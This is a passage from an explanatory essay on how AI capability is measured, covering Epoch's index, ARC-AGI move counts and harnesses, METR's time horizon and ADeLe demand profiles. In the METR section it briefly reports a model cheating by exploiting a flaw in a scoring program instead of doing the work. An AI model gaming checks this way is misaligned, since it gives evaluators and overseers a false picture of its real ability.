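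The method works on a table with so many gaps because some models have scores on more than one benchmark. Suppose that all slopes are 1, that an old model's only score is 50% on benchmark A, and that a new model's only score is 50% on benchmark B. A third model scores 88% on A and 12% on B. By the formula, its capability is two units above A's difficulty and two units below B's. B is therefore four units harder than A, and the new model is four units more capable than the old one, although they have no benchmark in common.

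This approach assumes that one number is enough to describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. They wanted to see how well the simplest version would work, and it works quite well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explains 71% of the variance on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

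### What a score of 167 means

Benchmark scores don't determine the zero or the unit of such a scale. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch's public index is instead anchored to two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 24 index points.

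Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and o1 a score of 142.3. In September 2026, its page *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model 167. The scale has no average of 100 and no norming sample, so these scores are unrelated to IQs, although they look similar.

Ratios between scores are not meaningful either. GPT-5's score is 1.19 times GPT-4's on the index and 1.66 times on the paper's scale, and both ratios describe the same difference. WinoGrande's difficulty is about 87 on the index by the conversion above, and an index score of 0 does not correspond to anything in particular.

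Differences between scores are more meaningful than the scores themselves. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing them with the gap between two familiar models. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra is about 0.7 of a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-5. They concede that this doesn't show what a model two jumps further on could do. A given lead also doesn't multiply the odds of success by a fixed amount, as it does on the W scale, because benchmarks have different slopes. A lead of 17 points doubles the odds on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but multiplies them by about 35 on one with a slope of 5.

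The index includes no human results, so it doesn't show where an average person or the most capable person would score, or whether 167 is above the human range. A model could overtake everyone alive between two updates, and the graph would show an ordinary rise. Leaving out human results is a strength in one respect, because the index can continue for as long as models differ on some benchmark, while IQ stops at the top of the population.

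Researchers could try to add people by having them take the benchmarks. But a single number would probably describe people even less well than it describes models, since someone who can do research mathematics may be unable to fix a bug in unfamiliar software. Tasks would also need to have the same order of difficulty for people as for models, which the example of long multiplication makes doubtful. Ho and colleagues translate the index into the length of task that a model can complete, and the two measures agree closely, but this brings back a human unit because task length is measured in human working time.

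People also keep two of their other roles. They write most of the problems, and they supply or check most of the answers.

### When every benchmark is too easy

In late 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models. One of these was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected version, or about 42 of its 43 problems.

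The last few problems change the estimate much more than those in the middle. If the slope is 1 and there are no other benchmarks, solving 22 of the 43 problems instead of 21 raises a model's estimated capability by 0.09 units. Solving 42 instead of 41 raises it by 0.72 units, nearly eight times as much. If a model solves all 43, the best-fitting capability is infinite. Ho and colleagues' procedure penalizes extreme values, so it would still produce a finite estimate, but that estimate would depend heavily on the penalty.

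Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If 3% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score 97%. The formula will then assign that model, and every better one, the same finite capability as a model that really gets 3% wrong.

By contrast, most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result.

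A single saturated benchmark does little harm to the index, because harder ones still separate the best models. If all the benchmarks saturated, the index would no longer show which of two leading models was better, or by how much. It therefore depends on a steady supply of tasks that are hard enough for some models to fail and whose answers somebody can still check.

### Can item response theory bear the weight?

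Each new benchmark also has to be linked correctly to the old ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) tested one such link using six models that had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. If the new test differs from the old one only in difficulty, a graph of new scores against old should have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.98 with the logistic curve that Epoch uses, 1.31 with raw percentages, and 1.98 with the logarithms of those percentages.

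The join looks sound if the logistic curve is the right one, but we can't tell that from the scores. Six models are also too few to show much. Costa's margin of error runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and he estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 models. Five joins that were each 10% out in the same direction would stretch the unit by 61% between the bottom of the scale and the top. Such errors can occur despite overlapping comparisons, as they did with Wedgwood's clay thermometer.

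*Position* (2025), a paper on the theories behind AI evaluation, notes that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates, because some questions count for more than others. For example, a test might have four questions of difficulty 0, two with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of 1. A model that gets only the two steeper questions right has a best-fitting ability of 0.42, while a model that gets only the other two right has −0.42, even though both answered half the questions correctly. The weighting makes sense if the steeper questions are better indicators of one underlying ability, but it is hard to justify if the two models just have different strengths.

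Han Jiang, Sunbeom Kwon and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in July 2026, in *Can we trust item response theory for AI evaluation?* Psychologists developed item response theory for large samples of people, whose abilities they could often assume to be normally distributed. In Costa's summary, Jiang and colleagues' simulations show that estimates for test questions and rankings of models can become unstable when the sample is small, clustered or not normally distributed. Samples of language models tend to have all three problems. Even 179 models is a small sample by the standards of human testing, and models come in families from a limited number of companies.

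Epoch's scale may have avoided the worst of the problems shown in a simulation. Ho and colleagues fit average scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions, and they report that their results change little when they vary the number of benchmarks a model must have taken. A gap as wide as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would probably appear under any reasonable method. But the top ten models in their results were within about 0.2 units, or five index points, of one another, so their order could easily change if the ranking is unstable.

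## Tasks scaled by human effort: ARC-AGI and METR's time horizon

Two other leading measures of AI use human effort as the unit, unlike Epoch's index. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, now counts the moves a machine needs in an unfamiliar game and compares them with the moves people needed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a model by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks the model can complete. Moves and hours are easier to picture than index points, but researchers can collect these figures only from people who finish the task.

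### How to buy a skill

ARC-AGI grew out of Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, since developers can give a program skill at a task through built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and copies the move from the stored situation most like the present one. With enough examples, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better prepared to learn the next game.

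He saw the same weakness in OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

For a single task, Chollet's measure of intelligence is roughly

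skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

He defines the last three terms using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a given computer. The object here is the "solution", the shortest program that does the task well enough.

- **Skill** is the level of performance that counts as solving the task, weighted by how much we value the task.
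- **Prior knowledge** is the share of the solution that the system already contains before it practises.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, as a share of the solution's length. If a slow learner fails to absorb something and meets it again, it counts again.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. (Chollet's text describes it as the share that these explain, but his formula gives the share that they don't.)

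Chollet averages this over the possible courses of practice, and then over all the tasks in some chosen range.

Suppose the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 of these bits, get another 400 from practice and work out the last 400 for themselves. One absorbs the practice at once, so its score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.67. The other has to see everything four times, which raises its experience from 0.4 to 1.6 and lowers its score to 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.6), or 0.22. Both end up equally skilled, but by this measure the first is three times as intelligent.

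The formula has no cutoff at the human level, and Chollet sees no reason to assume that people are as efficient as a learner can be. He still insists on human tasks, because he thinks we can only meaningfully assess intelligence over some range of tasks, and the tasks that matter to people are the only range we can handle at present. He regards human intelligence as specialised too, since people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

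### What the first test measured

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. The first ARC test, published with the theory in 2019, is meant to hold the formula's terms steady rather than estimate them. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The small number of examples limits experience. To limit prior knowledge, the tasks use only notions that psychologists think people are born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple shapes. Chollet kept some tasks secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

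The score was the percentage of tasks solved. Chollet listed this as a weakness, along with the lack of a measure of generalization difficulty. He also hadn't shown that the score predicted anything else.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most AI approaches scored below 20% on the test until 2024. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize is the foundation that now runs the tests, and Chollet is one of its founders.

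The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some of this skill came from developers training models on similar puzzles, perhaps without intending to target the test. A model can invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in the secret ones would be new to it. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the foundation notes that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC material in training, but not how much of its score came from that.

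### Counting moves

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, is closer to the theory. It consists of 135 small games that ARC Prize designed to be unlike existing ones. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Chollet had suggested something like this in 2019, when he proposed scoring test-takers by how much feedback they needed before they could do a task reliably.

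Each game has several levels. For each level that a machine completes,

level score = (human moves / machine moves)²

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human moves to machine moves so that wasteful solutions score low. If the human figure is 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, since players can sometimes finish the first one by luck. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

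The human figure comes from paid members of the public who had never seen the game. Ten people try each game, and ARC Prize takes the median number of moves among those who complete the level, using the higher of the two middle values when the number of finishers is even. Because this leaves out people who get stuck, a score of 100% is better than an average person's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but an average well under 100% is to be expected when the human figure excludes everyone who got stuck.

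ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each game. If only one person in ten could finish a game, there would still be a 26% chance that two or more of ten testers finished it, and ARC Prize might then include it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* raises this problem for the previous test and puts the human baseline there at around 50%. The problem may be smaller in ARC-AGI-3, since six or more people finished many of the games.

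### Two scores for one model

A language model's only record of its earlier moves is the text that the surrounding software, called a harness, passes back to it. ARC Prize's standard harness returns the model's visible notes but discards its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 pictures fit, while a person needs about 50 moves for the sixth level of one of the games.

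When OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It had good reason to be wary of custom software, because a harness built by researchers at Duke University had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

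From September 2026, ARC Prize published results from both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it:

| Model | Date | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
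| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

The first figure was rescored. *ARC-AGI-3 human baseline now means median, not outlier* explains that ARC Prize originally compared machines with an unusually efficient player and later switched to the median.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. The harness affects Astra's score more than how long it thinks, since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter on and reasoning switched off.

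The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models with each other, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. The adapter also gives no hints about the games, unlike software written by someone who has played them.

### What the cap hides

ARC-AGI-3 scores can't go above 100%. ARC Prize gives a machine some extra credit for beating the human figure on a level, but limits that credit so that one lucky exploit can't dominate the result. According to the foundation's text, a level can score at most 115%, but the printed formula squares 1.15 and so allows 132%. A second cap limits each game to 100%, or less if the machine leaves levels unfinished.

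The extra credit can therefore only make up for weaker results on other levels. By the printed formula, a machine that easily beats people on the first four of five levels can take 68% more moves than they do on the fifth and still score 100%. A machine also scores 100% whether it needs half or a tenth of the human number of moves on every level.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, complains that this prevents any measurement of superhuman performance and makes the score almost a yes-or-no answer to whether a machine matches the best human. The first complaint is right. The second is exaggerated, since the test separated 0.5% from 30% and 63%, and the standard is now the median finisher rather than the best.

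The move counts themselves have no cap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Without a cap on scores, a level completed with that average saving would score 429%. ARC Prize found that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules. It had expected machines to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game.

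So the raw count of moves can measure performance beyond human performance, but not far beyond it, because every game level has a minimum number of moves, even for a player who already knows the rules. Suppose people need 20 moves, Astra needs 10 and the minimum is 8. A more intelligent machine could save at most two more moves. It might not save even those, because no player, however intelligent, can tell which of two unlabelled buttons opens a door without pressing one.

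A low move count is also not quite intelligence as Chollet defines it, because his formula divides by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Moves are a rough stand-in for experience, but nobody has measured Astra's prior knowledge. A person with prior knowledge of 0.3 and experience of 0.6 has a total of 0.9. A machine that needs half the experience (0.3) but has prior knowledge of 0.7 has a total of 1.0, so the person still scores higher if the other terms are equal. In 2019 Chollet advised against giving such a test to systems that start with more knowledge than people do, which would seem to rule out any large language model.

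ARC Prize's count of moves also leaves out anything a model does internally, so a model may reason for an hour before each move. Astra's cheapest run with the adapter cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. Human testers cost about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they solved. Astra is therefore far less efficient than people when measured by money, though about twice as efficient when measured by moves. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts comparisons with human efficiency as useful evidence about behaviour but warns against treating human-like efficiency as the definition of good reasoning.

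### Measuring tasks in hours

METR's time horizon uses a different measure of human effort, the time people take to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as identifying the shell script among several files, take a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

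The researchers first timed people with relevant skills and took an average of the successful attempts as the length of each task. For some tasks they had to estimate the length. Then they ran each AI model on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to its successes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

This is the logistic model of item response theory, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. The logarithms are base 2, so doubling a task's length raises its difficulty by one. An AI model succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, because its ability then equals the task's difficulty. Item response theory ordinarily estimates difficulty from who passes and who fails. METR uses the time humans take instead, so adding stronger or weaker AI models doesn't change the difficulty of any task.

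METR originally gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Getting from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings. The slope is therefore 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41, which means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The rest of the curve follows:

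| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, and Opus 4.5 may finish in minutes what takes a person hours. The model also can't do every job of under five hours. By this curve, it fails at more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds, though that last figure relies heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A model with the same 50% horizon but twice the slope would be 80% reliable on tasks of nearly an hour and a half, so a manager would much prefer it.

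The unit also depends on whose time METR measures. Kwa and his colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained some of METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A five-hour horizon in contractors' time could be as short as 17 minutes in maintainers' time.

### Past the longest tasks

METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, for much the same reason that scores on a saturated benchmark are unreliable. Suppose one model has a horizon of 100 hours and another has 200, and both models' success rates fall with task length as steeply as Opus 4.5's. On ten tasks of 16 hours each, the first should succeed on about 7.4 and the second on about 8.1. Doubling the horizon adds less than one expected success, so luck could easily reverse the models' ranking.

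Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. If five people each spend a 40-hour week on one task, METR pays for 200 hours of skilled work to add a single point to the curve, and some of the five may fail the task. METR has measured human times for few of its long tasks, so most of their lengths are estimates. If those estimates are all double the true lengths, a horizon in that range will also be about double its true value.

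Time-horizon estimates have become unstable at the top of METR's scale. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Counting these runs as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. Kwa and his colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the gap represents more than two and a half years of progress.

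Even below 16 hours, the scale changed when METR revised its tasks. Costa compared the old and new horizons of seven models using the same method as for MMLU and MMLU-Pro. On logarithmic axes, the slope was 1.21, where a slope of 1 would mean that the revision had not stretched the scale. Two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 16 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 28 on the new one. With only seven models, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 47, but the revision probably stretched the scale, which also makes progress look faster.

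Independent checks are also scarce. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's survey of evidence on AI progress, 52 come from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so any bias in the tasks or methods is likely to affect them all.

### What an hour is good for

Still, measuring tasks in hours helps people plan. A company already knows what a day of a programmer's time costs and which of its projects take a week. It can compare these with a model's time horizon, preferably the one at 80% success, and decide what to delegate. A government that wants to know when AI could carry out a month-long research project can at least ask the question in METR's units. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are less concrete unless someone translates them into task length.

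Hours also have a true zero and can be added, the properties that made horsepower a useful measure. But difficulty doesn't add up in the same way. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. The model fails at many short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones, which means that much of a task's difficulty for it has little to do with length.

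Some tasks take people a long time only because people carry out simple steps slowly. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand involves a million single-digit multiplications, which would take about 278 hours at one per second. A few lines of code can do it almost instantly. Measured on that task alone, the program has a time horizon of more than 270 hours, but it is far less generally capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. METR limits this problem by choosing tasks that resemble skilled work, but that choice depends on human judgement.

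Researchers could only estimate how long a team of experts would need for a task that no human has finished. The estimate might be quite good for a large software project, because teams have built similar things before, but it would be a guess for a proof that mathematicians have failed to find for a century.

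## Ability profiles on scales anchored to the world population

An IQ, a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a time horizon each describe a system with one number, which doesn't explain why a model can get the top score on a test of academic knowledge but misread clocks half the time. Some researchers therefore want to replace the number with a profile, a list of separate abilities.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give an example in which a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of them. The system's average level is higher than the task's average demand (2.25 against 1.25). But it will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 in the second ability and the system has only level 2, and its strength in the third ability doesn't make up for that.

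### From a question to an ability

Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which make any question harder. Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three sample questions for each level.

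OpenAI's GPT-4o rates a question on one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before assigning a level. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a question like the following might get level 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling minds: "Suppose all A are B and some B are C, while no C are D and all D are E. What follows about A and E?" The correct answer is that nothing follows.

To measure a model's logical reasoning, the researchers use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the logical one. The question about A and E qualifies if none of its other 17 ratings is above 4. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve falls to 50%. A model with a logical reasoning ability of 4.3 should therefore answer level-4 questions like this one correctly slightly more than half the time, and level-2 questions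 much more often.

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, based on 3,785 questions. It answered 62% of them correctly. If the test had included each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, it would have scored below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Its ability also doesn't change when other models take the test, whereas on Epoch's index a new model's results can change every model's estimate.

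The ratings seem fairly reliable. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. But the raters sometimes disagreed, partly because some of the questions were beyond their expertise. This problem would get worse above the human range, since someone who can't follow a question can hardly tell whether it belongs at level 6 or level 9.

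As Zhou and colleagues say, their scales do not saturate, because they have no upper limit, but the questions do. The battery has few good questions at level 5, and the best models solved many of them. An ability estimate above 5 is therefore an extrapolation. It also depends on an artificial data point, zero success at level 20, which gets half the weight when the researchers fit the curve. They propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, which would need harder questions.

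### Predicting success on new tasks

To make their main predictions, the researchers train a small statistical model for each language model rather than using its profile directly. They train it on the language model's past successes and failures, using the 18 ratings of each question and the chance that a guess would be wrong. The statistical model then estimates the language model's chance of success on new questions.

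These predictions can be scored by comparing a question that the language model got right with one that it got wrong. A good predictor should usually give the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

For *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, the researchers also tried a single rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5. The table compares it with the 18 demands and with a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question:

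| What is new | 18 demands | Text of the question | One difficulty rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the questions | 84% | 84% | 73% |
| The whole task | 81% | 79% | 70% |
| The whole benchmark | 75% | 69% | 70% |

(The captions in the supplement to the *Nature* version seem to swap the last two rows, so the order here follows the preprint.)

The demands are the best predictors in the hardest cases. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, training the demand-based predictor also takes only four seconds on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the text-based one. But the predictions were less accurate for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, for which the figure fell from 85% on familiar tasks to 71% on new benchmarks.

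On new benchmarks, the single rating still provides about four-fifths of the improvement over guessing that the 18 demands provide.

### Levels as shares of humanity

Level 4 in logic and level 4 in history are comparable only if the two scales have a common unit. Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about a tenth as many people can solve a question at each successive level. Romero and colleagues want to turn this into a measurement:

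level = −log_B (share of the world population that would succeed)

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2, and one that only one person in 10,000 could answer is at level 4. (For their calibration, they use a version shifted by half a level, in which level 2 means about one person in 32.)

Both groups treat the levels as a ratio scale. The formula has a true zero, at a question that everyone would get right, and changing the base doesn't affect the ratio between two levels. The chance that two randomly chosen people would both solve a level-2 question is 1/100 × 1/100, which corresponds to level 4. So level 4 is twice level 2 on this scale of rarity, but this doesn't mean that it takes twice the ability.

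Zhou and colleagues' explanation, that doubling the demand halves the logarithm of the odds of success, can't be right for the curves they fit. At a success rate of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, but repeatedly halving a positive number never produces zero. Under this rule, a model that was likely to solve easy questions would never fall to a 50% success rate, however hard the questions became, so it would have no ability level.

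The formula also sets an upper limit. The base-10 logarithm of the world population, about 8 billion, is 9.9, so only one living person could solve a question at level 9.9. Level 12 would mean one person in a trillion, which, like an IQ above about 195, describes nobody alive. A different base would put the limit at a different level, about 14 for base 5 or about 6.6 for base 32, but it would still correspond to one person in 8 billion.

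Task demands also don't add up the way horsepower does. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it demands no more quantitative reasoning. ADeLe measures the extra work on a separate scale for length.

### Estimating what 8 billion people can do

No test has ever been given to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues collected questions with known human success rates from five sources:

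- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds (64 questions)
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for children of about 9 and 13 (300 questions)
- ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests taken mostly by students (25 questions)
- UK Biobank, a health study that gave a two-minute reasoning test to about 168,000 adults (13 questions)
- ReliabilityBench, a set of questions answered by 189 people in Britain and the United States (401 questions)

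The researchers then asked language models to convert each success rate into an estimate for the world population. For example, one PISA question asks how fast a man walks if his steps are 0.80 metres long and the number of steps he takes per minute, divided by that length, is 140. He takes 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of the 15-year-olds tested got this right, which would put the question at level 0.7 if those students were the whole population. The language model has to estimate what share of people of all ages would succeed, allowing for such things as missed schooling, forgotten lessons and dementia.

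Nobody knows the world population's true success rate, so the researchers tested the method on a similar problem whose answer was known. They gave the language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample. The estimates were good on ICAR, with an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when the subgroup's rate was used as the estimate.

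On TIMSS the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated with the true rates at only 0.53 to 0.71. Using the subgroup's rate unchanged gave an error of about 13 points and a correlation of about 0.83. The comparison is rough, because the second pair of figures is averaged over countries, but it gives little reason to think the language models helped. The correlation was about 0.59 for one group of countries, including the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 for another, including Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries, so a method for estimating world success rates has to work there.

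The language models' estimates of the world population's success rates also differ from one another. On the ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differed from the success rates of the people tested by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. The two models' estimates must therefore differ from each other by at least about 17 points on average.

Because the scale is logarithmic, an error in the estimated success rate has little effect on the level of an easy question, but even a small error can greatly change the level of a hard one. If the true rate is 20% and the estimate is 40%, the level is off by only 0.3. But if one person in 10,000 can solve a question and a language model overestimates the rate by 3 percentage points, the question gets level 1.5 instead of 4. A sample as small as ReliabilityBench's 189 people can't correct that error.

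Romero and colleagues also checked whether each level is ten times as rare as the one below. They estimated a separate base for each kind of demand, ranging from 1.26 for spatial reasoning to 32 for task length. With a base of 10, a level-5 question should be 10,000 times as rare as a level-1 question. With a base of 1.26 it is only 2.5 times as rare, and with a base of 32 about a million times. Either the rubrics are far from having a common unit or the language models' estimates are wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from these data. Comparing level 4 in logic with level 4 in history is therefore premature.

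### Is intelligence one quantity?

Better data might give the 18 scales a common unit. Researchers could then average them into a single score, but they would still have to choose the weights, as in the comparison of a chimpanzee with a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such choice must be arbitrary.

Like Legg and Hutter, Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence by the achievement of goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to divide them into types or weight the types. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different result. Restricting the list to what people are good at would make the choice easier, but they see no principled reason to do so. People can't detect electric fields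 in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nobody counts this against their general intelligence.

They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They therefore think one absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. They also doubt that an AI with an architecture different from ours will ever outperform people at virtually all intellectual tasks.

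The argument against a single number is strong, but how much it matters in practice depends on how closely abilities correlate. If systems that are better at one thing are usually better at the rest, most reasonable formulas will rank them in much the same order. The general factor found among language models suggests that this is often true of models on the usual benchmarks. It is much less true when comparing a model with a person.

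Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, say that intelligence isn't a single quantity, though they are sometimes accused of treating it as one. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that one mind can still be far beyond another. People are far more capable than chimpanzees, even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either. This is compatible with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument. The comparison shows that a large gap is possible without a single scale, but not that AI will create such a gap.

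### Ranking without weights

Three invented profiles show when systems can be ranked without deciding how much each ability counts:

| System | Logical reasoning | Science knowledge | Modelling minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 |

A is ahead of B on every scale, so it gets a higher total however we weight the three abilities. In mathematical terms, A dominates B. Whether C ranks above or below A or B depends on the weights. With equal weights, A averages 4.3, C 3.3 and B 2.7. If knowledge counts for 70% and the others for 15% each, C averages 4.25 and A 4.15. If logic counts for 70% instead, B averages 2.85 and C 2.6.

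To establish that one system dominates another, we only need to know which is higher on each scale. The scales don't need a common unit, equal intervals or a true zero, so the problems with Romero and colleagues' bases don't matter here. The world population doesn't matter either, since one machine can dominate another even if both are above every human on every scale. But dominance doesn't show how far ahead the better machine is, and establishing it requires questions hard enough to separate the two.

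Dominance also becomes rarer as the number of scales grows. If 18 abilities were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen systems would dominate the other in about one in 131,000 comparisons. If the abilities were normally distributed and every pair correlated at 0.5, this would happen in about one in ten.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require dominance on every scale. A loses to C only if knowledge counts for more than two-thirds of the total, assuming the other two abilities count equally. A person might likewise lose to a chimpanzee on some scale, but only a very lopsided weighting would put the chimpanzee ahead overall. A lead that holds under all but lopsided weightings is good enough for most purposes, although people may disagree about which weightings are lopsided.

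Even strict dominance depends on which scales are included. For example, a person no longer dominates a pocket calculator if a scale for multiplying large numbers is added.

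## Universal intelligence: average success over all computable environments

Any list of abilities leaves something out, and someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Legg and Hutter tried to escape both problems by including every task that a computer could set and basing the weights on the length of a program. Their measure is

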